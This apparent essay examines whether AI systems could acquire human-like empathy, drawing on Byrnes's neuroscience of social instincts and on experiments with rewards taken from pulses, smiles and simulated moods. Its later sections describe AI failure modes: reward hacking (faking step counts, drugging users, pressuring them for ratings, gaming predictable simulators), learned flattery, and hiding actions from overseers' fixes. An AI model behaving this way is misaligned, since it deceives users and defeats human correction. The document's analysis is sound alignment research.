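Suppose an AI has 1,000 conversations a day, 100 with people and 900 with other programs. Its detector correctly flags 95% of the people as human but also flags 5% of the programs. That makes 95 correct detections and 45 false alarms, so about a third of the conversations it flags are with programs. The developer could make the detector stricter, so that it flags only 1% of programs but also only 80% of people. False alarms would fall from 45 to 9, while the number of people missed would rise from 5 to 20. If programs make up a large enough share of the conversations, even a good detector will produce more false alarms than correct detections.

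Both of these triggers respond only to whoever is sending the messages. If a landlord asks an AI to draft an eviction notice, the tenant has the most at stake but sends no messages. To include the tenant, the trigger would have to respond when the AI thinks about a person, not just when it hears from one. Byrnes's short-term predictors are meant to do this, so one trained on video of people should also respond to a person the AI was only reading about. No one has shown that a predictor trained on faces would also respond to a name in a legal document. Another approach is to look inside the trained model for its concept of a person and use that directly. With either method, the AI would also need to distinguish real people like the tenant from fictional characters.

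### When the detector misses people

Byrnes describes detection errors as a problem of getting the right "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare counts for the AI. An AI whose detector failed to recognize people might feel nothing for us, just as humans mostly feel nothing for bacteria.

A face and voice detector can miss ordinary people whom an AI could meet in one hospital, such as a surgeon in a mask, a deaf person who signs instead of speaking, and someone with motor neuron disease who talks through a synthesizer. A detector that combines several cues would catch most of these cases, since the surgeon still talks and the person with the synthesizer still has a face.

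People who appear only as data would be harder to detect. An AI that plans ambulance routes works with map coordinates and response times, and one that reviews insurance claims works with codes and amounts. Their decisions affect thousands of people whose faces and voices never reach a sensor. Human planners have some of the same difficulty, which is one reason charities put a single child's face on a poster. But a human planner who has known sick people can usually imagine the patient behind the number. An AI would do so only if its predictor had learned to respond to indirect descriptions like codes and response times.

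An agent may also have an incentive to avoid detecting people. Byrnes thinks humans constantly and half-consciously decide whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends largely on which feels better. If an AI receives a penalty whenever it detects someone suffering, it can avoid the penalty by helping, but also by pointing its camera elsewhere or accepting work in which the victims appear as codes. A more accurate detector doesn't remove this incentive.

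### When it fires on the wrong things

False alarms are common among primates. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* notes that people see faces in cars and clouds, and even assign them an age, a gender and an emotion. Adult monkeys make a more consequential mistake when the trigger that attaches a mother to her infant attaches her to a toy. In an account from Harvard Medical School, the neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone, who also worked on the welders' mask study, describes macaque mothers that bonded with stuffed toys shortly after giving birth. She made eight such observations of five mothers over ten years, and suggests that the toy's softness mattered more than its appearance or any sound.

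People rarely let their affection for toys go far. A girl may love her teddy bear, but her parents won't spend their savings on its medical care, because they know that it feels nothing. An AI might know this too and still be rewarded for helping the bear. Byrnes worries that it could care for teddy bears with resources that should have gone to people. A household robot with this problem might go back into a burning house to rescue a doll while a person was still trapped inside.

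Avatars and other AIs are a bigger worry than dolls, because they can ask for things. A companion app might have an animated face that cries when its user tries to delete it. A detector that responds to the face and the sobbing would give the user's AI assistant a reason to side with the app. A fraudster could exploit this by showing an AI agent a synthetic video of a desperate customer. Software is also easy to copy. If there were a million copies of the crying app, each would set off a false alarm, and an AI that added up everyone's happiness could come to give the copies more weight than the people of a large city.

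Byrnes calls a detection "false" when it differs from what the designers hoped for, but the designers could be wrong. If some AI systems turned out to have feelings, a detector that excluded all of them would be working as intended while leaving out beings that matter. People can revise this kind of judgment. Byrnes points out that someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. An AI that could revise its moral circle in the same way could correct its designers' mistakes, but a persuasive enough avatar could also convince the AI to care about it.

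## From detecting a person to caring about one

An agent can be good at detecting people without caring about them, like a burglar checking whether anyone is home. For detection to lead to compassion, some reward has to depend on how the other person feels. But we can't sense other people's feelings directly, so we infer them from cues such as a smile or a sigh.

### Why a fixed circuit can't recognize a sad friend

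Suppose you hear that your friend Zoe has failed an exam, and you feel bad for her. If an innate reward circuit produces that feeling, something has to connect the circuit to your thought about Zoe. This is the grounding problem. The genome can't have made the connection in advance, because you learned about Zoe and exams during your lifetime.

A learning algorithm needs some signal that marks the right answers, so saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough either, as Byrnes points out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. When a child learns to flinch at a stove, the burn provides that signal, but Zoe's exam does nothing to your body.

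The genome could roughly specify the kind of data in a pattern, such as sound, because different regions of the cortex handle different kinds of data. But two thoughts can consist of the same kinds of data and still be very different. In Byrnes's example, one thought is hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute, and the other is hearing from Jun that Fang does.

### Reading someone else's feelings with one's own

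Byrnes's solution relies on an overlap between thoughts about other people and thoughts about oneself. Some of the neurons that represent a punch to your stomach also represent a punch to someone else's. A short-term predictor that has learned to predict a cringe when you are punched will therefore respond weakly when you watch another person being punched. He calls this weak response a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. Envy and schadenfreude would depend on it too, so it doesn't necessarily lead to kindness.

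The overlap isn't enough by itself. The brain also has to treat the response as information about the other person and keep it from fading as the predictors learn that watching a punch doesn't hurt. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, last revised May 2026), Byrnes proposes a circuit that does both by controlling what a person pays attention to and when the predictors learn.

The preparation happens while you pay attention to your own body. The cortex's models of your feelings then have to match the signals from your body, so the pattern for pleasure is active only when you feel pleasure. A short-term predictor receives these patterns and learns which ones accompany the Steering Subsystem's pleasure signal. Byrnes calls this kind of predictor an interoceptive concept finder, because it picks out the concept of pleasure from many unlabeled patterns. Meanwhile, you learn that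 pleasure and smiling go together, partly by noticing yourself smile.

The predictor stops learning when your attention leaves your body, but keeps producing an output. Suppose you are reading a novel about a man in a rage. The pattern for rage is active in your cortex, but you may be only mildly angry, or not angry at all. If the predictor kept learning, it would start to unlearn the link between the pattern and the feeling.

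Now Zoe walks in smiling. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to her face or voice and trigger what Byrnes originally called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In April 2026 he renamed it the social attention reflex, because it is more like a startle than a lasting state. The reflex has its own short-term predictor, so thinking of Zoe can also trigger it when she isn't there.

The reflex briefly shifts your attention from your own body to Zoe. Your models of feelings then no longer have to match your body's state, so they fit your thoughts about Zoe instead. Her smile activates the pattern for pleasure, and the predictor responds as it would to your own pleasure. But the Steering Subsystem treats this response as Zoe's pleasure because it arrives through a gate that opens only during the reflex.

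An earlier version of the post contrasts the concept finder with an ordinary predictor. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, the ordinary predictor learns to predict your stress when you see her. The concept finder responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed. The brain can have both predictors at once, so it can keep your reaction to her separate from your impression of her mood.

Two further settings turn Zoe's apparent pleasure into a reward for you. One runs from friend to enemy and determines whether the reward is positive or negative. The other is your level of physiological arousal on noticing her, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. As a rough formula:

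reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose friendship is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and Zoe's pleasure is 4. If she is a friendly neighbor who raises your arousal to 1, you get a reward of 4. If she is a boss you like and she raises it to 3, you get 12. If she is an enemy who raises it to 1, you get −4, but you would get +4 if she were suffering. Byrnes suspects that very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, which would make the formula too simple. He leaves the friendship setting mostly to other instincts, but suggests that it rises when thoughts of a person coincide with good things, such as being given food when hungry.

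A thought can trigger this reward, and the reward is still real. *Social drives 1*, a follow-up that Byrnes published in November 2025, uses spiders to explain why that matters. If the brain penalized people only when they saw a spider, they would learn to close their eyes. Closing their eyes doesn't help because a predictor also triggers the penalty when they believe a spider is near. In the same way, you can be unhappy about a friend's suffering when the friend is in another country.

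### Sympathy and approval

The circuit's effects depend on whether you regard the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you. Byrnes names the four combinations.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friends to think well of you |
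| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with your enemies |

The circuit doesn't detect what Zoe is thinking about. But many of the events that set off the reflex most strongly, such as eye contact or someone saying "hey", happen when the other person is thinking about you. If Zoe's pleasure is most rewarding at those moments, you'll learn to want her to be pleased with you in particular.

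This would also explain why some people crave admiration but have little compassion. Someone who barely notices strangers in the distance but reacts to eye contact would mostly get rewards for being liked. Byrnes thinks nearly the opposite is true of many autistic people, who notice people readily but avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, and so get fewer rewards for being liked. He predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

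An AI's balance between the rewards would depend on its training. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that watching videos can produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. Approval Reward requires live conversation. Unlike a system trained on recordings, a chatbot whose users address it all day might learn much more about being liked than about other people's welfare.

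Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward would be safe alone. An AI with a strong Sympathy Reward and nothing to oppose it might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps people from doing such things because they want to see themselves as respecting other people's wishes. But Approval Reward also encourages flattery, and he expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since people's immediate reactions depend on how it comes across.

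### How confident Byrnes is

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later steps of his argument. He regards the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the steps in which attention shifts, learning pauses and the predictor reads another person's feelings. He calls the particular social drives "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best. These include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which an AI developer would most want to copy.

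He also hasn't located most of the circuit. He suggests finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing the cells it connects to and studying them one by one to see which produces the reflex. Until somebody does this, the main support for the circuit is that it would explain a lot of everyday behavior.

Animal experiments are consistent with the theory but don't rule out other explanations. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed a trapped stranger if it belonged to the strain they had grown up with. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. This looks like a friendship setting that depends on experience. Byrnes concedes that these results may have a simpler explanation, such as rats finding a happy rat's squeak innately rewarding.

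The theory also implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people feel, not what they see or believe, because the Steering Subsystem has signals for pain and pleasure but no concept of, say, a saxophone. Byrnes thinks this matches everyday experience. A possible counterexample is that most people would feel sorry for a happily married friend on learning that the friend's husband was cheating. Byrnes could reply that they are imagining how the friend will feel on finding out. But if they would still feel sorry when they were sure the friend would never find out, the theory would need another source for that pity.

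### Removing the body

Suppose an engineer builds this circuit into an AI that has no body. Much of it would still work, including the face and voice detectors, and the gate would take a few lines of code. The friendship setting could be a positive constant, which would rule out schadenfreude. The engineer could also give everyone the same arousal level, so that the AI didn't care more about powerful people.

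The interoceptive concept finder fails, though. In a person, it learns what pleasure is by comparing patterns in the cortex with a signal that accompanies the person's own pleasure, but the AI has no bodily feelings to compare. After enough video, the AI will have learned patterns that predict when someone is about to laugh, cry or slam a door, and one of these may be as good a concept of pleasure as any human's. But nothing marks that pattern as pleasure, so the reward circuit can't use it. Turning the AI's attention away from its body also does nothing, because it has no body.

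If the AI learns by reinforcement, it does have something like pleasure, because it receives rewards of its own. The engineer could train the concept finder on those rewards. However, an AI doesn't smile when it completes a task, so the sight of a smile wouldn't activate the pattern for its own success. It would have to connect its own success with people's pleasure through situations it shares with them. It might recognize a programmer's satisfaction at fixing a bug, since it fixes bugs too, but it would have no experience comparable to grief or getting warm after a cold walk.

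In Byrnes's circuit, any kind of displeasure could train the predictor. This would explain how Danziger's patients, who feel no physical pain, can still sympathize with an injured person. An AI without a body, however, would lack nearly all the usual sources of displeasure.

Leaving out even one emotion might cause trouble. Byrnes notes that an AI with no spite might fail to recognize spite in people, and suggests that developers might have to include it at a very low level, or only temporarily during training. Leaving out anxiety could also make it easier for an AI to look away from suffering. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes asks why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend when looking away would feel better. Part of his answer is that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and part is that anxiety makes it hard to think about anything else.

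### Three ways to label feelings

Byrnes lists three ways to provide the missing labels. Developers could give the AI human-like emotions, find concepts of emotions inside a trained model and label them, or write those concepts by hand.

Artificial emotions would come closest to copying the brain. The AI would have internal signals for pleasure, anger and so on, and its concept finders would train on them. These labels could keep up with what the AI learns. Someone who first hears of burnout at thirty can connect the idea to their own exhaustion, and an AI with something like exhaustion might do the same. But nobody knows how human emotions work in enough detail to program them. Byrnes thinks a complete wiring diagram of the human brain, with a great deal of work to interpret it, might make this possible. The emotions would also have to arise in situations like the ones that cause them in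 people, because feeling pleasure whenever its processor cooled down, for example, would teach an AI very little about why people laugh.

Labeling the concepts in a trained model would make artificial emotions unnecessary. The AI would learn about people by watching them, and programmers would then use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, to find the AI's concept of pleasure and connect it to the reward circuit. Byrnes currently leans toward this approach, but he worries about what happens after the programmers attach the labels.

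Suppose programmers label an AI's concept of distress and then leave the label alone. The AI keeps learning, and a year later it represents suffering with a dozen finer concepts that have no labels. The reward is still attached to the old concept, which the AI hardly uses. To prevent this, the programmers could keep updating the labels, perhaps with data from a classifier that recognizes distress. But then the classifier's mistakes end up in the labels, and these mistakes are likely to get worse as new technology creates situations missing from its training data. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma. If forced to choose, he would mostly keep updating, because that is what happens in people.

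The dilemma suggests that a substitute for the body has to do more than label each feeling once. A person's own feelings keep supplying new labels for decades. These labels are imperfect, but people are fairly good judges of whether they are in pain.

Writing the concepts by hand would copy what evolutionary psychologists think the genome does. Byrnes guesses that this approach is "kinda incoherent". A programmer can easily list emotions, but it is difficult to specify how each one relates to faces, tones of voice and situations like failing an exam, and the AI has to learn those relationships anyway. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, though, evolution managed something similar, and Byrnes is probably too pessimistic.

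All three approaches would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotion. Giving an AI feelings of its own may also be worthwhile even if labeling works. Byrnes hopes that an AI that innately dislikes confusion could come to take pride in honesty. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers, and then want to be someone those people would admire. An AI that loved understanding things might similarly come to admire people who explain them truthfully. He isn't sure whether the AI would need human-like emotions for this to happen.

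### Could empathy arise by accident?

Byrnes's circuit needs several specialized parts. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that the basic form of empathy needs none of them. An animal can't experience every possible situation, so its brain learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding new situations will be. If the animal represents its own pain and another animal's pain in similar ways, the reward model will rate the other animal's pain as somewhat bad too. Keeping the two representations completely separate would mean learning every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others.

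Millidge notes that nearly every animal species studied shows some sign of empathy. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive shocks, and they will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. In one study, brain recordings of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents showed that they initially responded to the pain of both groups, but their response to the other side's pain then dropped. Millidge takes this to mean that empathy is the default and that people learn to suppress it. But an innate circuit like Byrnes's, with a friendship setting that takes a moment to act, could produce the same sequence.

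This theory is fairly encouraging for an AI without a body. Empathy should increase as the AI's representations of human experiences become more similar to its representations of its own. Training on human writing might make them more similar, but they might stay different because the AI runs in a data center, has no single body, and can copy itself. Millidge also expects more capable models to generalize more broadly, although they may also draw finer distinctions.

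Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that the brain would soon correct the error. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both likes one because of the other. It's also easy to tell eating tofu yourself from watching your friend Ahmed eat it, because only eating it leaves you full.

This could happen quickly. Suppose a child's reward model adds up the values of all active concepts and divides each correction equally among them. The child gets a hug worth 10, so "hug" and "me" are each worth 5. When the child then sees Ahmed being hugged, the model predicts a reward of 5 because "hug" is active. No reward arrives, so "hug" falls to 2.5 and "Ahmed" to −2.5. If the child keeps alternating between getting hugs and watching Ahmed get them, the reward predicted for Ahmed's hugs falls from 5 to 1.25 and then to about 0.3.

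Byrnes accepts that such empathy may appear briefly in early childhood and that the overlap between representations lasts, but he thinks the motivation doesn't last unless something stops the brain from correcting it. His circuit does this by pausing the concept finder's learning and by issuing a real reward when a friend seems happy. Both theories therefore accept the overlap, but they disagree about whether it needs an additional mechanism to become compassion.

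A developer can choose when an AI stops learning. If the developer froze the child's reward model right after the first hug, the 5 points for Ahmed's hugs would never disappear. A deployed AI that no longer learns would keep whatever empathy was left at the end of training. But a long training run that included many other people's experiences, with no reward for them, would leave very little empathy.

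Some experiments have tested parts of this idea. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) trained small neural networks on a game about a frog and a toad, in which energy loss stood in for distress. Under some conditions, the networks used shared patterns for their own distress and the other character's, which supports the claim about overlap. But the game was designed to promote cooperation, and the networks learned from examples of correct moves, so the thesis doesn't test whether empathy survives when the only corrections come from selfish rewards.

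A designer can also use the overlap deliberately. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) proposed Empathic DQN, an agent that combines its own expected reward with an estimate of how good things are for other agents. It makes the estimate by evaluating their situation as if it were its own. The method assumes that some things, like physical harm, are bad for everyone. An AI without a body that evaluated the situation of someone standing in the rain this way might find nothing wrong.

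### Stopping at the sight of distress

The psychologist James Blair proposed a simpler innate mechanism in 1995. Many animals break off an attack when the loser shows submission, and Blair suggested that crying and sad or frightened faces similarly interrupt human aggression and are unpleasant to see or hear. A child who hits others and makes them cry would therefore come to dislike hitting, and later the thought of it. This largely avoids the grounding problem, because a brainstem circuit could detect crying without any concept of sadness.

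Blair's theory was an attempt to explain psychopathy. In 1997 he and his colleagues measured how much prisoners sweated when they looked at pictures. Psychopathic prisoners reacted less than others to people in distress but about as much to threatening images, which suggests a specific problem with distress rather than a general lack of emotion. The theory's predictions about moral judgment have less support. Blair expected psychopaths to have trouble distinguishing harmful acts from breaches of convention, and found this in a small study. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders in 2012, overall psychopathy scores didn't predict who could make the distinction.

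In a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes doubts that innate reactions to facial expressions explain much, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a problem for any theory based only on faces, but a theory could also include innate reactions to crying, which blind children can hear.

Of all these theories, Blair's depends least on having a body and would be the easiest to copy. A developer could train a classifier to recognize crying and frightened faces, then have it interrupt and penalize the AI. This would probably restrain the AI without making it very kind. A robot might stop pushing someone who began to cry but have no reason to fetch them a blanket. It might also stop halfway through vaccinating a frightened child. The system would also miss a tenant who opens an eviction notice at home, unless it had learned to associate such notices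 with distress.

### Learning to love whoever keeps you warm

Shir Atzil, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in 2018 that people may not be born with a brain system for social attachment. A newborn can't feed itself, stay warm or calm down without help. Caregivers meet these needs, so the baby learns that their presence predicts relief, much as a mouse comes to like a flavor paired with relief from hunger. On this view, other people become rewarding because they help regulate the baby's body.

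Touch may be part of how detecting a person leads to caring about one. Burleson and Quigley (2019) note in *Social interoception and social allostasis through touch* that signals from C-tactile fibers reach the posterior insula, so researchers count them as interoceptive even though another person usually causes them. Burleson and Quigley speculate that every kind of social touch can directly affect how the body regulates itself. Byrnes also classifies affectionate touch as interoception. A hug could therefore count both as contact with another person and as a change in one's own bodily state.

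Harlow's monkeys are evidence against a version of this theory based only on food, since they clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one fed them. Atzil and colleagues could reply that the cloth mother calmed the infants, which is also a form of regulation. That is reasonable, but if anything soothing counts as regulation, it's hard to think of an attachment the theory couldn't explain.

It is also unclear why the attachment would outlast the need. When a reader of *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that children might learn to care about others because they depend on them, Byrnes replied that he spent his childhood learning not to drive, yet started driving as soon as he was old enough. Once he could support himself, he no longer needed his parents to be healthy and happy, so a purely learned concern for them should have faded. One possible answer is that adults still regulate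 each other's bodies, for example by calming a partner after a bad day.

This theory makes the most pessimistic prediction for an AI without a body. People can't soothe a system that has nothing to regulate, so it would have no reason to find them rewarding. A developer could add simulated needs that only people can meet, but the AI would then have a reason to value whoever met them, including someone using it to commit fraud. It would also have little reason to value people who couldn't help it, whereas Yoshida and Man's coupled agents helped a partner that never did anything for them.

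### Fish that keep company without a social reward

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has produced social behavior without social reward or simulated needs. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, put neural networks into virtual fish and raised them in virtual tanks that copied the conditions of an experiment on real fish. The virtual fish learned by reinforcement from curiosity, an internal reward that encourages exploration. Like the real fish, they came to prefer members of the group they had grown up with, and they spontaneously separated into groups.

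The laboratory has found similar results for other behavior. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) describes agents that learned to move as a group without programmed rules for how to interact. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) trained 20 artificial fish together in one tank for comparison with real fish. They saved the networks at 20 points during training to track how the distances between the fish changed. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, by Lee, Wood and Wood, models imprinting with reinforcement learning and curiosity, without the dedicated mother detector in Byrnes's sketch. *Solving the origins of knowledge* concludes more generally that social brains can develop without any innate code specific to social life.

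One plausible explanation is that other fish are the most interesting things in a bare tank. Strangers should be harder to predict, and therefore more interesting, so it's a little surprising that the fish preferred their own group. Early experience must also matter. Whatever the explanation, the experiments weaken the argument that an animal that seeks company must have an innate reward for it. They don't show that real fish lack one, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

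These fish had virtual bodies that could see and swim, but they had no hunger or pain. An AI without bodily needs might therefore learn to seek out people if its training rewarded curiosity and people were the most interesting part of its surroundings. But swimming near another fish doesn't require concern for it, and the experiments didn't test whether one fish would give something up to help another. Curiosity could even work against concern. A person in a crisis is usually harder to predict than one reading quietly, so a curious AI might prefer the crisis and have no reason to end it.

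## Rewards taken from human bodies and reactions

A curious AI might have no reason to end a person's crisis, but a developer could give it one by measuring people's reactions to it and rewarding it when they feel better. Sensors and software can detect pulses, smiles and opinions, so the AI wouldn't need a body or feelings of its own. Early experiments used such readings to teach simulated cars to drive. More recent experiments have used them to train chatbots, which can influence the people whose reactions determine their rewards.

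### A driver's pulse

When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood from the skin toward the muscles and vital organs. An optical sensor on a fingertip registers this as a smaller pulse. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) turned that reading into a reward. They had four licensed drivers each spend about 20 minutes trying to find the way out of a simulated maze of walls and ramps, and recorded each driver's pulse along with the view from the car. When one driver hit a wall while swerving around another obstacle, the driver's pulse had begun to shrink before the impact, earlier than a penalty for crashing would have come.

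McDuff and Kapoor then trained one neural network per driver to predict the size of the pulse from the video alone, on a scale from 0 (most frightened) to 1 (calmest). They trained on the first three quarters of each recording and tested on the rest. The typical error was between 0.10 and 0.12 for three of the drivers and 0.19 for the fourth. Random guessing did much worse, but it is a weak baseline. The main driving results used the network for the driver with the largest error, although the other networks reportedly gave similar results.

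No human took part after that. The network received images from the simulated car's camera, and the car learned by reinforcement from a combined reward:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The task reward was for speed in one test, distance from the start in another, and reaching a goal in a third. Hitting a wall ended the run and subtracted 10 points.

With the pulse reward alone (λ = 0), the car stayed safe by barely moving. With the task reward alone (λ = 1), it learned slowly. It learned faster on all three tasks when the two were mixed, and a λ of around 0.25 worked well. An example with invented numbers shows why a mixture can beat either reward alone. Suppose the task is to drive fast, with speed measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

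| What the car does | Speed | Predicted pulse | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.25 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks in an open space | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Drives fast in an open space | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drives at top speed beside a wall | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1 |

A car rewarded only through the pulse signal has an incentive to park, while one rewarded only for speed drives into the wall until it has crashed often enough to learn not to. Combining the two rewards favors driving fast where there is room.

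The evidence that the pulse reduced collisions is indirect. A collision ended a run, so McDuff and Kapoor measured how long each run lasted. Runs became longer sooner when the pulse made up more of the reward, but a car that hardly moves also has long runs. In a further test, the pulse supplied the whole reward in the first run and less than 2% of it by the 95th. Those runs lasted longer than runs with a constant mixture, so the pulse may be most useful early in training.

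McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network had learned only to estimate how close the walls were. They replaced its output with a reward based on the exact distance to the wall, and the car did worse. They think the network also responded to other dangers, such as turning at speed in a tight space.

### Smiles at the wheel

Cameras and sensors can also pick up reactions other than fear. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) recorded the faces of five people who explored a similar maze for an average of 11 minutes each. They used software to score the smiles and trained a network to predict a smile from the view ahead.

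This time the researchers used the reward to choose steering angles rather than to train the car by reinforcement. They first trained a car to imitate a human driver, and it gave each of five steering angles a score. They then added six times the predicted smile to each score, and the car chose the angle with the highest total. For comparison, they added the pulse reward to the same imitation driver. Each version drove for 2,000 seconds and restarted from a random place after every crash.

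| Version | Collisions | Average seconds before a collision | Average area covered per run (m²) | Area covered per second (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 38 | 53 | 727 | 13.8 |
| Imitation and pulse | 23 | 88 | 953 | 10.9 |
| Imitation and smiles | 27 | 80 | 1,059 | 13.3 |

The pulse reward prevented more crashes, and the smile reward led the car to cover more ground. But the car with the smile reward covered slightly less ground per second than the imitation driver, so it explored more mainly because it crashed less.

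Neither experiment tested concern for people. The drivers were alone in the maze, and their pulses presumably reflected fear for themselves or for the car. A network trained on real roads might also predict a racing pulse when a pedestrian is in the way, and a car rewarded for keeping the predicted pulse low would avoid hitting people. However, seeing an injured person at the roadside also makes the heart race, and the car could restore its reward by driving away.

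A study that McDuff and Kapoor mention comes closer, because its program's reward depended on how the program affected people. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used people's smiles to train a program that draws sketches, and viewers then responded to its drawings with more positive facial expressions. However, a sketching program has few ways to make people smile.

Researchers have also used brain signals as rewards. When a person notices an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In 2017, Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues used this response to teach a robot which action a person's gestures called for. The signal is convenient because the person doesn't have to press a button. But it marks a mistake rather than unhappiness, so it wouldn't teach a robot to comfort anyone.

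### Taste, pain and sleep, as reported by the user

The most ambitious proposal comes from David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that companies usually train language models on the opinions of raters who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. For a cake recipe, they would rather reward the AI when somebody has baked the cake and found it tasty than when a rater thinks the recipe looks good.

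"Welcome to the Era of Experience" counts signals from people's bodies and reactions as grounded rewards. An AI can't taste cake, but a user could report how it tasted, and that report could serve as the reward. Users could also report how tired they were after exercise or how much a headache hurt. A health assistant's reward might be based on the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity.

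Any one of these would make a poor goal alone, so Silver and Sutton suggest learning how to combine them. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward, and the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. They argue that this could catch mistakes early. For example, if an AI was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

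Byrnes replied within weeks, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He points out that an AI rewarded through a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise forever. Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this, because the AI could pressure them into giving good ratings. Byrnes argues that every possible combination of measures is dangerous, however cleverly a system chooses among them.

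A fitness app can't force anyone onto a treadmill, and its developers could fix the reward if the app found a way to fake the steps. Byrnes agrees that this kind of repair works today, but he expects it to fail once an AI can foresee the repair and hide what it is doing. He limits his argument to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks language models are generally kinder than such agents would be because they pick up their habits from human writing.

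The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether people will still be able to correct a powerful AI. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on people having that ability but does little to ensure they keep it.

### Training on a simulated person's mood

Training a language model to respond to upset people takes an enormous number of conversations, more than human volunteers are likely to provide. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to play the upset person. They gave this simulator a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it estimated how the person would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasted up to ten turns, and the reward was the final score divided by 100.

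The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a small model on 500 such scenarios. Its average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Some of what the model learned evidently carried over to everyday chat, which the training hadn't covered. Its score there rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9.

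Wang and colleagues call the rewards verifiable because the simulator derives every change in the score from explicit reasoning. That makes a score easy to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would have felt the same. They report that the scores correlate with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is somewhat reassuring, but the correlation might weaken once a model has trained to raise the score. By default, the same model simulated the person in both training and testing, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that simulator scores highly.

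*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes the same problem in agents trained to carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the simulator's replies were very predictable, the agents found phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable responses from it. Their training reward kept rising while their real skill declined. A simulator with more varied replies largely prevented this. A predictable simulated friend, used to train an AI to comfort people, would probably have the same weakness.

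Developers can also make the simulated person harder to win over. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust, and has instructions not to accept apologies too quickly. A generic acknowledgment changes either score by only one or two points. A reply that deals with the person's actual problem can change it by three to five, and larger improvements normally require several good replies in a row. These rules reduce the reward for empty sympathy, but not for a convincing lie that solves the person's problem.

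The choice of what to measure matters too. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a reward for empathy with one for a captivating, humanlike style. Rewarding that style might make a companion app more enjoyable, but it would also reward the app for keeping a lonely user talking when a call to a friend would do more good.

### Sympathy from videos and approval from conversation

Because videos can train only Sympathy Reward, Byrnes would add live conversation to train Approval Reward. He suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a person could give the AI a problem and say "great!" after watching it find the solution.

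Videos have a safety advantage that he doesn't emphasize. Nothing the AI does can change how a person in a recording feels, so it can't learn to manipulate that person, though it also can't learn to help them. An AI that watched a thousand hours of people crying and being comforted might learn to predict what comforts them, but it would never have comforted anyone. Eventually it has to act on living people, and its reward will then depend on how they respond.

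Byrnes notes that programmers would have much more control over whose approval influences an AI than parents have over which friends influence their teenagers, because programmers could use a video classifier to make only certain people's approval rewarding. But they would have less control over how the AI wins that approval. A chosen person might approve of one answer because it is honest and of another because it is funny or agrees with them. Since the rewarded answers would have only that person's approval in common, the AI could learn to please the person rather than to be honest.

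### When the detector is right

In earlier examples, such as the poster of a smiling face, the detector made a mistake, but a reward for pleasure can go wrong even if the detector is perfect.

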